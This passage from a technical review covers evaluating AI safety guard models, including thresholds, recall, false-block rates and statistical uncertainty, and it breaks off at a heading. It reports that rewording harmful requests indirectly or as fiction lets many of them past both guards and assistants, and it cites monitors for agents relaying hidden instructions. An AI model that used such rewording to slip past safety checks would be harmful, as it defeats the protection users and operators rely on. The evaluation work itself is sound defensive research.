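Wording alone can have a similar effect. Karne also trained a version of the guard on all three wordings of the harmful requests but only the original wording of the harmless prompts. At its 1% threshold, this version blocked 0.7% of 2,000 new harmless prompts in their original wording and 16.1% of the same prompts reworded to be indirect. It had apparently learned to treat indirect phrasing as a sign of harm. When the training data also included the harmless prompts in three wordings, the share of indirect prompts blocked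 fell to 1.1%.

Even two collections of ordinary chat can give quite different curves. When Karne measured the 1% limit on LMSYS-Chat-1M, another set of real conversations, every guard needed a stricter standard for blocking. The original Qwen3Guard missed 330 of 344 harmful requests, compared with 245 when the limit was measured on WildChat. A later section covers whether a threshold chosen on one collection keeps its false-block rate on another.

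### Which harmful turns are in the sample

Recall varies with the sample in the same way. Cognetti and Krishnamachari took 520 of their harmful prompts from AdvBench, a set written for research on attacks, and 200 from the unsafe half of XSTest. The average Jev score was 0.98 for the AdvBench prompts and 0.87 for the unsafe XSTest prompts. Their counts give two points on each curve:

| Threshold | AdvBench prompts blocked | Unsafe XSTest prompts blocked | Harmless XSTest prompts blocked |
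|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 517 of 520 (99.4%) | 181 of 200 (90.5%) | 24 of 250 (9.6%) |
| 0.9 | 510 of 520 (98.1%) | 151 of 200 (75.5%) | 1 of 250 (0.4%) |

A team with only AdvBench would probably raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9, which avoids 23 false blocks and misses just seven more harmful prompts. On XSTest, the same change misses 30 more harmful prompts out of a much smaller set. Recall on the two sets combined is 96.9% at 0.5 and 91.8% at 0.9, but those figures mostly reflect AdvBench, which supplies 72% of the harmful prompts. That share comes from the sizes of the benchmarks and is unrelated to what users send.

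Differences between benchmarks could come from their topics as well as their wording. To separate the two, Karne took 647 harmful requests and had a language model write an indirect, a direct and a blunt version of each. For example, one blunt version is a demand for a plan to rob an old woman, and the indirect version is a question about a character in a story. Two human annotators checked 100 of these sets. One judged that all three versions made the same request in 97% of the sets, and the other judged that they did in 100%.

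At the thresholds that blocked 1% of WildChat messages, the guards caught these shares of the 647 requests:

| Guard | Indirect | Direct | Blunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 59% | 74% | 76% |

WildGuard is an open guard model, and gpt-oss-safeguard is an OpenAI model that reasons about a written policy before giving a verdict. The ranking of the guards depends on how the requests are worded. Of the four guards, gpt-oss-safeguard is the best on indirect requests and the worst on blunt ones, so a team using a benchmark of mostly blunt requests would reject it.

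The area under the ROC curve reflects little of the drop in recall. For Qwen3Guard, recall at the 1% limit falls from 99% on blunt requests to 40% on indirect ones, while the area under the curve falls only from 1.00 to 0.85.

These results come from single English messages. The two annotators often disagreed with the intended order of the direct and blunt versions, but they mostly agreed on which version was least explicit, so the contrast between indirect and blunt wording is more reliable than the one between direct and blunt wording.

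### What the guard adds to the assistant's own refusals

All the recall figures above treat a blocked request as harm prevented. But a well-trained assistant refuses many harmful requests by itself, and blocking those changes little. Let $a$ be the share of harmful requests that the assistant answers when there is no guard, and $r_a$ the guard's recall on those requests. The guard's own contribution is

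$$g = a\,r_a$$

Let $a$ be the share of harmful requests that the assistant would answer without the guard, and let $r_a$ be the fraction of those that the guard blocks. The guard then prevents answers to a share $a r_a$ of harmful requests, which can't exceed $a$ however low the threshold. The share that still gets an answer is $a(1-r_a)$.

The stored answers in the Jev study make $g$ easy to calculate. Without a guard, the assistant answered 527 of the 720 harmful prompts. At a threshold of 0.5, Jev blocked 698 prompts, but the number answered fell by only 510, to 17, because the assistant had refused the other 188 blocked prompts anyway. Recall was 96.9%, and the guard's contribution, $g$, was 70.8%.

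At a threshold of 0.5, Jev's recall was higher on AdvBench (99.4%) than on the unsafe XSTest prompts (90.5%), but its contribution was higher on XSTest. The assistant already refused a third of the AdvBench prompts and only 11% of the unsafe XSTest ones, so Jev prevented answers to 66.7% of the AdvBench prompts and 81.5% of the XSTest ones.

These figures still overstate the harm prevented, because Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted every reply as an answer unless it was empty or contained one of 14 refusal phrases. One of the two researchers read 40 of the recorded answers to harmful prompts and found six safe. If the same share of the other answers was safe, Jev prevented about 430 harmful answers at this threshold, not 510.

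A similar calculation would help to explain why the best threshold for Jev depends on what one measures. F1 for classifying prompts was highest at 0.60, while the best threshold for the whole system, including the assistant's refusals, was 0.74. A higher threshold does less damage when the assistant refuses some of the prompts that the guard lets through. However, the whole-system result also uses a different measure, the average of F1 for harmful prompts and F1 for harmless ones, which puts more weight on false blocks. The published results don't separate the two effects.

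#### The redrawn curve

A guard's contribution can be much smaller than its recall if the guard and the assistant tend to miss the same requests, and Karne found that they do. He sampled eight replies to each request from Gemma-4-31B-IT and counted the request as answered if at least one reply gave the harmful help. The model answered 340 of the 647 indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. It answered 60 of the requests in their original benchmark wording, so for at least 587 of the 647 requests in that wording, a block would have prevented no harmful reply.

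He identified 344 requests that the model refused when they were worded bluntly but answered when they were worded more softly. In the next table, the vertical axis of the trade-off curve is the share of these requests that each guard stopped, instead of ordinary recall. Since the model answers the softer form of every request, $a$ is 1 and this share is the guard's contribution.

| False blocks on WildChat | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen3Guard | WildGuard |
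|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0% | 13% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 12% | 36% |
| 1% | 7% | 29% | 49% |
| 2% | 10% | 52% | 61% |
| 5% | 15% | 70% | 77% |
| 10% | 21% | 75% | 89% |

At a 1% false-block rate, an ordinary curve for bluntly worded requests would show recall of 94%, 99% and 99% for these guards, while the redrawn curve shows 7%, 29% and 49%. The redrawn curve also keeps rising where the ordinary one is nearly flat. Allowing 5% false blocks instead of 1% would gain Qwen3Guard at most one point of recall on blunt requests, but it gains 41 points on the requests that the model answers. A team with only the ordinary curve would see no reason to lower the threshold.

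Karne had two automated graders judge the answers against the original, unsoftened requests, because an indirect request might be milder, in which case the model would be right to answer it and the guard right to let it through. For 86% of the 344 requests, both graders rated at least one answer harmful. The human annotators rated nearly all of a sample of 200 answers harmful.

The overlap probably occurs because the guard and the assistant both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne tested this in Qwen3Guard by measuring the average change in its internal activations between the indirect and blunt versions of a request. He then added that change to the guard's activations while it processed other indirect requests, without changing their text. Among requests that the assistant answers, the share flagged rose from 26% to 100%. Random changes of the same size had no effect. This is one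 experiment on one guard, but it fits the rest of the results.

Karne's results also suggest that a second guard may add little. Karne tried all 21 pairs of seven guards, including some that read the assistant's activations. When pairs blocked if either guard did, and each pair's total false blocks were held to 1%, none did better than the best single guard.

#### How the contribution can change the choice of threshold

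Suppose the 40 harmful turns in the example log are all user requests, of which the assistant answered 16 and refused 24. The split in this table is invented, like the rest of the log.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked (of 40) | Answered requests blocked (of 16) | Legitimate turns blocked (of 960) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 38 | 14 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 11 | 38 |
| 0.7 | 28 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 3 | 1 |

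Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 adds 28 false blocks and catches six more harmful requests. By the ordinary count, the change is worthwhile if a miss is at least as bad as 4.7 false blocks. But the assistant would have refused three of those six requests anyway, so the change prevents only three harmful answers and is worthwhile only if each is at least as bad as 9.3 false blocks. A team that considers a harmful answer as bad as eight false blocks would choose 0.5 from the ordinary curve and 0.7 from the one corrected for the assistant's refusals.

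The correction requires a log recorded while the guard blocked nothing, because a blocked prompt has no reply to examine. If the harmful labels are on the assistant's replies, no correction is needed, because the assistant produced every turn labeled harmful.

Catching a request the model would refuse anyway seems to have some value, although Karne says it adds nothing. The model may answer when the user tries again, and its next version may be more compliant. A stopping guard also prevents the user from rewording the request in the same dialogue. A team could reasonably give a guard partial credit for blocking such requests.

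#### The guard's share of refusals

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, propose a figure that a team can calculate without an unguarded run. They divide the number of blocks by the total number of refusals that reach users:

$$\text{guard's share} = \frac{\text{guard blocks}}{\text{guard blocks} + \text{model refusals}}$$

When a guard blocks a prompt, it sends a fixed message instead of the model's reply, so the team can find the blocks by exact match on that message and have a judge count the other refusals.

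Researchers tested WildGuard in front of two models, using sets of 100 disguised harmful requests. It blocked 28 to 30 requests per set and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the guard accounted for 41% to 45% of all refusals. When they gave the guard the undisguised requests, which a live guard would never see, it blocked 98 and accounted for 99% of refusals. When the requests arrived as images, which WildGuard can't read, it accounted for 0%. Reporting only the total number of refusals would hide these differences.

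Zhang and colleagues point out that the share doesn't measure harm prevented. The guard acts first, so its share includes every request that both it and the model would refuse. In the tests where WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 requests, the number of successful attacks was only 9 to 20 lower than with no guard.

Another of their guards, GuardReasoner-VL, can read images and blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests presented as images. In front of Qwen3-VL, it reduced harmful answers only from 6 to 0, because the model already refused most of the requests. In front of Pixtral, which usually answered them, it reduced harmful answers from 60 to 2. A guard's contribution therefore has to be measured again whenever the assistant changes, even if the guard's recall stays the same.

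### Why a sweep can be flat

Some sweeps find that the threshold hardly matters. *HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) reports one of the few sweeps on stored multi-turn dialogues. Its benchmark has 1,000 scripted sets of user messages, each five turns long. In half, the user wants help manipulating someone, for example to get money from a partner. In the other half, the user fears being manipulated and wants advice.

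A language model labels each turn, and the guard adds up points for the labels. Requests for money disguised as affection get 5 points, cutting someone off from friends gets 3, and a proper refusal by the assistant gets −4. The guard also keeps a running total that fades over time:

$$c_t = \max(0,\ \lambda c_{t-1} + r_t)$$

$r_t$ is the score of turn $t$, $c_t$ is the running total, and $\lambda$ is the share of the previous total that carries over. The guard stops the dialogue if $r_t$ is at least 5, $c_t$ is at least 6, or certain severe labels appear. Both $r_t$ and $c_t$ can go far above 1, unlike most guard scores.

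Tan and colleagues varied the turn threshold from 4 to 6, the threshold for the running total from 5 to 7, and $\lambda$ from 0.70 to 1.00. At every setting, the guard stopped 49.5% of the dialogues in which Llama-3.2-3B was the assistant and 46.3% of those in which DeepSeek-v4-pro was.

This flat result mainly shows that the tested thresholds were too low. The median score of the manipulators' turns was about 13 to 15, so most of these turns were well above the highest threshold. A sweep of the example log with thresholds from 0.01 to 0.03 would probably look much the same. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are saturated in this range, but they also describe the results as robust to nearby choices. That is correct for the range they tested, though it doesn't mean that a threshold of 12 would work as well.

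The design would have kept the line fairly flat even with a wider grid:

- The severe labels stop a dialogue whatever the thresholds are. By themselves they stopped 45.5% of dialogues with Llama and 43.7% with DeepSeek, so no higher threshold could have brought the rates below that.
- The guard skipped every dialogue in which the user was a potential victim, because the researchers supplied the user's role. This fixed the false-block rate at zero and meant that the guard could stop at most 50% of dialogues.
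- The sweep counted every stopped dialogue as a successful refusal, without judging it again.

A live service doesn't know which users are manipulators. When Tan and colleagues removed the exemption, the results varied somewhat across the sweep. False blocks fell from 8.4% of victims' dialogues at the lowest settings to 7.6% at the default ones with Llama, and from 7.4% to 5.2% with DeepSeek. The guard missed no more manipulators at the default settings, so the lower ones had no advantage in this data. Results were the same at the default and highest settings. The three settings also differ in $\lambda$, which rises with the thresholds and makes the running total larger, so they don't show the effect of the thresholds alone.

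A sweep can also be flat because the scores bunch at one end of the scale. In Karne's tests, gpt-oss-safeguard gave so many scores close to 1 that its threshold for 1% false blocks was within 0.00000001 of 1. A grid with steps of 0.01 would miss every threshold with a false-block rate below 1%, except 1 itself. The verdict on 17% to 25% of requests also changed between repeated runs at this threshold, so Karne took a majority vote of three runs.

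Drawing the curve from the sorted scores instead of a grid avoids both problems. If a fixed rule or an exemption then keeps the curve from reaching (0%, 0%) or (100%, 100%), the gap shows how much of the guard's behaviour the threshold doesn't control.

### What a published curve should report

Karne asks researchers to report recall on the requests that the model would answer, alongside the usual benchmark figures. For readers to apply a curve to their own service, it should come with several other details:

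- A separate curve for each source of legitimate and harmful turns, with the number of items in each. At least one legitimate source should contain harmless turns that look risky.
- The number of harmful requests that the assistant answered without the guard, the name and version of the assistant, and the rule for counting a reply as an answer.
- The distribution of scores for harmful and legitimate turns, shown next to the thresholds tested.
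- Any rule that blocks or exempts a turn regardless of its score, with results for that rule alone.
- The unit that the curve counts (prompts, turns or dialogues), and what the replay assumes after a block.
- Who or what judged harm, and how much the results change with another judge.

The choice of judge can matter more than the threshold. Tan and colleagues used four language models to judge the outcomes of their main tests. Without a guard, one judge labeled an average of 9% of dialogues harmful and another labeled 50%, although the sets of assistants differed slightly. Three of the judges labeled far fewer dialogues harmful once the guard had acted on the stored dialogues. For the fourth, Llama-3.2-3B, the share rose from 50% to 70%, apparently because it often counted refusals as harmful help.

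Karne publishes the score and label of every item, and Cognetti and Krishnamachari publish their results for each prompt. Such item-level data is the most useful thing to publish because a team can drop the prompts that don't resemble its traffic, reweight the rest and draw its own curve. The team would still have to run the harmful requests through its own assistant to find out which ones the guard needs to catch.

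## Statistical theory: how small logs and choosing after looking mislead

A replay counts exactly what a threshold would have done to the stored turns. The team wants to know what it will do to next month's turns, and the log is only a sample of what users might send. As predictions, the counts would therefore be somewhat off even if the service didn't change. They tend to be too favourable if the team picked the threshold because it did well on the log, and even more so if the team has spent months improving the guard on that log.

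### Exact intervals

At a threshold of 0.9, the guard in the example log makes one false block in 960 legitimate turns, a rate of 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.3%, the team would expect about three false blocks but would still see one or none about 22% of the time. The log therefore can't rule out a true rate of 0.3%.

An exact interval contains every true rate that the count can't rule out. For a 95% interval, the upper limit is the rate at which a count this low or lower would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower limit is the rate at which a count this high or higher would have that probability. For $x$ blocks in $n$ turns, the upper limit $p_U$ solves

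$$\sum_{i=0}^{x}\binom{n}{i}\,p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

The common shortcut of adding and subtracting two standard errors works badly for rare events. For one block in 960, it gives an interval of −0.1% to 0.3%, which includes impossible negative rates and has an upper limit about half the exact one.

| Threshold | Recall | 95% interval | False-block rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
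| 0.3 | 95% | 83% to 99% | 10.0% | 8.2% to 12.1% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 70% to 94% | 4.0% | 2.8% to 5.4% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 53% to 83% | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.9% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 25% to 57% | 0.1% | 0.003% to 0.58% |

The recall intervals are wide because the log has only 40 harmful turns, and more legitimate turns wouldn't narrow them. The team would need about four times as many harmful turns, or 160, to halve the width. Finding that many would mean labelling about 4,000 turns at a prevalence of 4%, or 160,000 at 0.1%.

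The log is enough to distinguish thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7, even though their recall intervals overlap. A guard at 0.5 blocks every turn that it would block at 0.7, so its recall can't be lower. The difference in recall is the share of harmful turns that score between the two thresholds. In the log, that share is 6 of 40, with an interval from 6% to 30%.

The break-even ratio between the two errors is less certain. By the cost rule, 0.5 beats 0.7 if a miss is at least as bad as 4.7 false blocks, but that figure comes from only 34 turns, 28 legitimate and 6 harmful. The exact interval for the harmful share of such turns is 6.8% to 34.5%, which puts the break-even point anywhere from about 2 to 14 false blocks per miss. A team that counts a miss as ten false blocks should still choose 0.5, because the best estimate of the break-even point is 4.7, but the log doesn't rule out that 0.7 is better.

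The true false-block rate may also be above zero even when the log shows no false blocks. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no false block in $n$ legitimate turns is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%, the team therefore needs about 3,000 legitimate turns with no blocks. With one false block, the team needs about 4,700 turns, and with two, about 6,300.

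### Turns from the same dialogue

These intervals assume that turns are independent, but a guard's mistakes cluster within dialogues. A second false block in the same dialogue therefore adds little information about how often the guard makes mistakes.

The effective sample size is the number of independent turns that would give an estimate of the same precision. For dialogues of equal length it is

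$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where $m$ is the number of turns per dialogue. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how alike the guard's verdicts are within a dialogue. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the guard always blocks all of a dialogue's turns or none.

The example log averages 4.8 legitimate turns per dialogue. With $\rho$ at 0.3, its 960 legitimate turns are equivalent to about 450 independent ones, and with $\rho$ at 1, to only 200. In that worst case, showing a false-block rate of at most 0.1% would take 3,000 dialogues, or about 14,400 turns. The harmful turns are spread over 20 dialogues, two in each. If the guard always caught both or neither, the interval for recall at a threshold of 0.9 would widen from 25–57% to 19–64%.

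The team rarely knows $\rho$, but instead of estimating it, the team can use a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole dialogues. A program draws 200 dialogues at random from the log's 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the turns of each dialogue it draws, recomputes recall and the false-block rate, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results for each measure is its interval. If turns within a dialogue are alike, the results vary more from draw to draw and the interval widens.

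Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, used this method with request templates instead of dialogues. He tested DonkeyRail, a guard that flags an AI agent's reply if its wording is close to the records the agent retrieved. Such a reply may be passing on a hidden instruction. His 192 legitimate test replies came from 24 request templates, with eight source records for each.

At a threshold of 0.5, DonkeyRail wrongly flagged 70 of the 192 replies, or 36%. If the replies were independent, the exact interval would be about 30% to 44%. Resampling whole templates gave 22% to 52%, about as wide as an interval from 40 independent replies. Some of the extra width arises because Xiao let the mix of tasks vary between draws. Requests to quote a record or reuse its template made up half the test but produced 68 of the 70 false alerts, so the false-alert rate changed with their share.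 The interval would be narrower for a service with a fixed mix.

A bootstrap is unreliable when the event is rare. The example log has one false block at a threshold of 0.9. About 37% of the resamples would omit the dialogue that contains it, and few would include that dialogue more than three times, so the interval would run from 0% to about 0.3%. The exact upper limit is 0.58%, even if the turns are independent. If the log had no false blocks, every resample would have none, and the interval would be 0% to 0%. An exact interval computed on dialogues is safer for rare events. For one interrupted dialogue in 200, it runs from 0.01% to 2.75%.

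### When a few high scores set the threshold

So far we have assumed that the team fixes the threshold in advance. If the team instead sets it to produce a certain false-block rate on the log, the threshold is itself an estimate, and it may depend on a handful of legitimate turns with unusually high scores.

*What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (Karne and Balaji, 2026) shows how much this can matter. The paper tested guards that screen instructions for a robot in a simulated kitchen. The robot's control model can't refuse, so the guard has to catch harmful requests. The tasks were ordinary, such as turning on a stove, but a stated reason made them harmful. In the implied version of one request, the speaker wants a cat to learn that the stovetop isn't her spot. The direct version adds that the heat will burn her paws, and in the blunt version the speaker says he wants to burn them.

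Because guards are usually tuned on chat messages, Karne and Balaji reset each threshold using 71 harmless robot instructions, so that the guard flagged one of them (1.4%). They then loosened the threshold so that the guard flagged two, then four, then seven.

If the 71 scores are independent and have no ties, we can work out how far the true false-block rate may be from 1.4%. For each harmless instruction, let $u$ be the share of all possible harmless instructions that score at least as high. Since each instruction is a random draw, $u$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. If the threshold equals the highest of the 71 scores, the true false-block rate is the smallest of the 71 values of $u$. That smallest value exceeds $u$ only if all 71 do, which has probability $(1-u)^{71}$, so its density is

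$$71\,(1-u)^{70}$$

This is the Beta(1, 71) distribution. Its mean is 1/72, or 1.4%, and its middle 95% runs from 0.04% to 5.1%. A team that believes it has set a rate of 1.4% may therefore have a true rate almost four times as high, or close to zero.

A threshold just above the second-highest score would also flag the same single instruction. The distribution is then Beta(2, 70), with an interval from 0.3% to 7.6%. The exact interval for one block in 71, from 0.04% to 7.6%, covers both cases.

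More generally, if a threshold is set at the $k$-th highest of $n$ harmless scores, its true false-alarm rate follows Beta($k$, $n+1-k$). The next table gives the middle 95% of that distribution. It also gives the share of robot runs with implied harm in which the robot completed the task and the guard raised no flag. Qwen3Guard appears with and without strict mode.

| Harmless instructions flagged (of 71) | True false-block rate | Llama Guard 3 missed | WildGuard missed | Qwen3Guard missed | Qwen3Guard strict missed |
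|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% to 5.1% | 75% | 58% | 90% | 81% |
| 2 | 0.3% to 7.6% | 70% | 50% | 61% | 73% |
| 4 | 1.6% to 11.9% | 65% | 33% | 54% | 50% |
| 7 | 4.1% to 17.5% | 62% | 13% | 33% | 36% |

Flagging seven of the 71 harmless instructions instead of one cuts the share of harm missed from 58–90% to 13–62%. The false-alarm rate can be higher than the 9.9% measured on those 71. At the same setting, the ordinary version of Qwen3Guard flagged 13 of 51 (25%) harmless instructions written to match the harmful ones.

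A single harmless instruction can greatly change a guard's measured miss rate. Qwen3Guard missed 85% of the runs with directly worded harm when its threshold was set to flag one of the 71 harmless instructions, but only 19% when it was set to flag two. If a team had happened to leave out the highest-scoring instruction, it would have measured a 19% miss rate with one of the remaining 70 flagged.

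The Beta result also implies that a threshold that only just meets a false-block limit on the log has a nearly even chance of exceeding it on new traffic. In the example log, a 1% limit allows nine false blocks among the 960 legitimate turns. If the team lowers the threshold as far as it can within that limit, the true false-block rate will exceed 1% about 40% to 50% of the time, depending on where the threshold lies between the ninth- and tenth-highest legitimate scores.

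### Resampling with the threshold held fixed

A bootstrap usually resamples the test data and keeps the threshold fixed. It therefore measures how results for that threshold would vary between test sets, but not how the threshold itself would vary if it were set on a different calibration set (the labelled data used to choose it).

The omission hardly matters if the calibration set is large. Karne and Balaji first set each guard's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless chat messages. By the Beta result, the true flag rate on such messages is then between about 0.8% and 1.2%, so they could reasonably treat this threshold as fixed. For the thresholds set on only 71 instructions, they resampled both those instructions and the harmful reasons. Qwen3Guard missed 85% of directly worded harm at its threshold from the 71 instructions, with an interval from 5% to 98%.

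Even that interval doesn't account for thresholds higher than the original. A resample can't contain a score above the highest in the original set, so its threshold can only match the original or fall below it. About 63% of resamples contain the highest score, which gives them the same threshold. A new set of 71 instructions might well include a higher score, which would raise the threshold and let more harm through.

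Xiao also calibrated a threshold for DonkeyRail and kept it fixed when he resampled. He set it just above the fourth-highest score among 192 legitimate replies, so at most three could cause false alerts. None did, presumably because the highest scores were tied. On new templates, the same method gave 15 false alerts in 192 replies from one AI model and 69 in 192 from another.

We can roughly estimate how much of this could be bad luck. The calibration replies came from 24 templates. If replies to the same template tend to be flagged together, the calibration set could be equivalent to as few as 24 independent cases. None was flagged, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 14%. Bad luck could therefore explain the first model's 7.8%, but is unlikely to explain the second's 36%. The request templates and the record format both changed between calibration and test, so the experiment can't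 separate their effects.

Whether to resample the threshold depends on the question. A team that will deploy a threshold it has already chosen needs the interval for that exact threshold, calculated from data that wasn't used to choose it. A researcher who claims that one guard beats another at 1% false blocks also needs to include the uncertainty in both thresholds, because anyone who repeats the comparison would set new ones. Xiao's test used the default threshold of 0.5, so it had no calibration step to resample.

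### Choosing the best of many settings

Every result on a log is partly due to luck. When a team compares settings and keeps the one that scores best, it tends to pick one that was lucky as well as good, and the luck doesn't carry over to new data. Selection optimism is the amount by which a setting looks better on the data used to choose it than on new data.

Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a guard on 100 legitimate turns, and every version truly blocks 2% of such turns. Each version has a $0.98^{100}$, or 13%, chance of blocking none of them. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one has a perfect record is

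$$1-(1-0.98^{100})^{20}\approx 94\%$$

The team would almost certainly find a version with no false blocks and might well report it as an improvement, although all 20 are equally good.

The next table repeats the exercise with a log the size of the example log. Every version truly catches 70% of harmful turns and blocks 4% of legitimate ones. The table gives the average result of the version that looks best on each measure.

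| Versions tried | Highest recall on the log (truly 70%) | Lowest false-block rate on the log (truly 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 78% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 83% | 2.9% |
| 100 | 87% | 2.5% |

The optimism in recall is much larger because the log has only 40 harmful turns. In practice, versions of one guard share many of their mistakes, which reduces this optimism. If the errors in their measured recall had a correlation of 0.9, the optimism with 20 versions would fall from 13 percentage points to about 4.

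#### Why thresholds overfit less

Choosing among a thousand thresholds on one score is less misleading than choosing among even 20 independent versions of the guard, because the thresholds are nested. Moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the decision only on turns that score between those values, so the results for neighbouring thresholds have nearly the same sampling error.

A standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, puts a limit on the harm. If $r(t)$ is the true recall at threshold $t$ and $\hat r(t)$ is the recall measured on $n$ independent harmful turns, then

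$$P\Big(\max_t|\hat r(t)-r(t)|>\varepsilon\Big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

With 95% confidence, the recall measured on 40 harmful turns is within 21 percentage points of the true recall at every threshold simultaneously. Testing a finer grid of thresholds doesn't widen this margin, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of thresholds. For the false-block rate, the same formula gives a margin of 4.4 points with the 960 legitimate turns.

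The problem returns when the team also searches over things that change the scores. It might try ten prompts for the guard, five lengths of history to show it, five rates at which a running score fades and four sets of weights. That makes 1,000 different scores, each with its own trade-off curve. To cover all 1,000 curves with the same confidence, the margin for recall must grow from 21 points to about 36. The guard of Tan and colleagues has many possible settings to search, since it uses points for each label, a carry-over share and two thresholds.

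#### Evidence from medical tests

Medical researchers have the same problem when they choose a cut-off for a test. In small studies, they often choose the best cut-off and estimate its accuracy on the same patients (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2020, *Bias in diagnostic accuracy estimates due to data-driven cutoff selection*). This often biases the estimates, particularly in small samples, according to work by Leeflang and colleagues cited in *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation*.

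The size of the bias is known for the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire on which people who score at or above a cut-off count as possible cases. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* drew simulated studies from a large pool of real participant data and picked the best cut-off in each one. The best cut-off in the full pool was 8.

| Participants per study | Range of chosen cut-offs | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
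|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 6.4 points |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 1.8 points |

Sensitivity is the medical term for recall. Specificity, the share of healthy people whom the test correctly passes, stayed within one point of its true value, probably because healthy people outnumber people with depression, so their results are less noisy. When every study used a cut-off of 8, chosen in advance, the average estimates matched those for the whole pool.

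These studies varied only the cut-off on a single fixed score, so they are a fair guide to a plain threshold sweep. With 1,000 cases the optimism was small, although it would probably be larger in a log where only 4% of turns are harmful. The chosen cut-off was far less stable than the accuracy estimate.

How much the chosen threshold varies between samples also depends on the rule used to choose it. *Optimum binary cut-off threshold of a diagnostic test* compared three rules on simulated data. Maximising Youden's index gave the cut-off with the smallest bias, but that cut-off varied a good deal from sample to sample. A rule that fitted distributions to the scores of healthy and sick people varied least, but it usually set the cut-off too high. Fitting a smooth curve is also risky for a guard whose scores bunch near 0 and 1.

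Levis and colleagues warn that researchers who find an unusual cut-off in a small study sometimes conclude that their patients differ from others and need their own cut-off. A team that tunes separate thresholds for children, programmers and customers in France could easily make the same mistake, because each subgroup has fewer turns than the whole log.

### Measured optimism in tests of guards

Three recent tests of guards let us compare results on the tuning data with results on other data. In most of them, the results on the tuning data overstated performance only slightly, though none of the comparisons is entirely clean.

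#### A misuse-monitoring benchmark

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested guards on records of AI agents at work. In some records, a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests. The guard scores the messages from 1 to 10, and a record is flagged if any score reaches the threshold. For their main results, they chose each threshold on the evaluation data itself, taking the one with the best result among those that flagged at most 10% of harmless records.

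To measure how much recall was overstated, they also set the thresholds on a random tenth of the harmless records and tested them on the rest, repeating this for 500 random splits. The average overstatement was 0.0 points for guards built on one model and 0.2 points for those built on another.

This is expected with a limit on false alarms. Lowering the threshold can never reduce recall, so the best threshold is always the lowest one the limit allows. The harmful records don't affect this choice, so there is little opportunity to exploit luck in them.

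The benchmark's second measure credits a guard only if its first flag falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. On this measure, the published results were about 12 points higher than those from the random splits, and two guards swapped order. A guard that reads the whole history and judges the agent's latest action fell from 43% to 26%, while a simpler one that reads only the latest message stayed at about 33%.

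Pramod and colleagues attribute the 12 points to the rule for setting thresholds, not to overfitting. Lowering the threshold can make a guard flag too early, so the best threshold for timing is often higher than the limit requires. The published results use that higher threshold. The rule used in the random splits was based only on harmless records and did not include timing.

Their explanation is convincing, but it means the 12 points don't measure selection optimism. A cleaner test would be to choose the threshold with the best timing on half of the harmful records and measure its timing on the other half. With about 1,060 harmful records and a single threshold to choose, the optimism would probably be a few points at most. Still, anyone who took the published 43% as a forecast for that guard under a simple false-alarm rule would be badly wrong.

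Each random tenth used for calibration held only about 58 harmless records, so the false-alarm rate was also uncertain. In one published split with a target of 10%, the actual rate on the remaining records ranged from 1.3% to 13.0% among the guards listed. Sampling error alone would give roughly 4% to 19%, so the 1.3% is probably due to tied scores, which make the rate change in jumps.

#### Safety Sentry

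Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a guard that decides whether an AI agent should carry out an action, ask the user first, or refuse. One threshold separates carrying out from asking. For their main results, they chose this threshold using the 1,436 test records, where 0.68 gave the lowest total of two error rates: asking when the agent should have acted, and acting when it should have asked.

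They then repeated the process with part of the training data set aside for choosing the threshold, which gave a threshold of 0.65. Accuracy on the test records was 91.09%, compared with 91.02% for the threshold chosen on the test records themselves. The sum of the two error rates was also slightly lower, at 9.75 percentage points compared with 10.01.

Selection can't make a threshold perform worse on the data used to choose it, so either the guard must have differed slightly between the two runs or the result was due to chance. The comparison therefore can't measure optimism to within a fraction of a point, but it does suggest that the optimism was small. That makes sense because Chen and colleagues were choosing one number on a large test set, and accuracy barely changed as the threshold moved.

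Their thresholds for individual services deserve more caution. The best threshold was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system, and they attribute the differences to higher-risk services needing a more careful guard. That may be right, but the test set averages only 86 records for each of the eight services. If each service has the same class split as the whole test set, each of its error rates is based on about 30 records, and one record changes the rate by about three percentage points. In the PHQ-9 data, samples of about this size produced cut-offs from 2 to 21 even though the populations did not differ.

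#### Lattice

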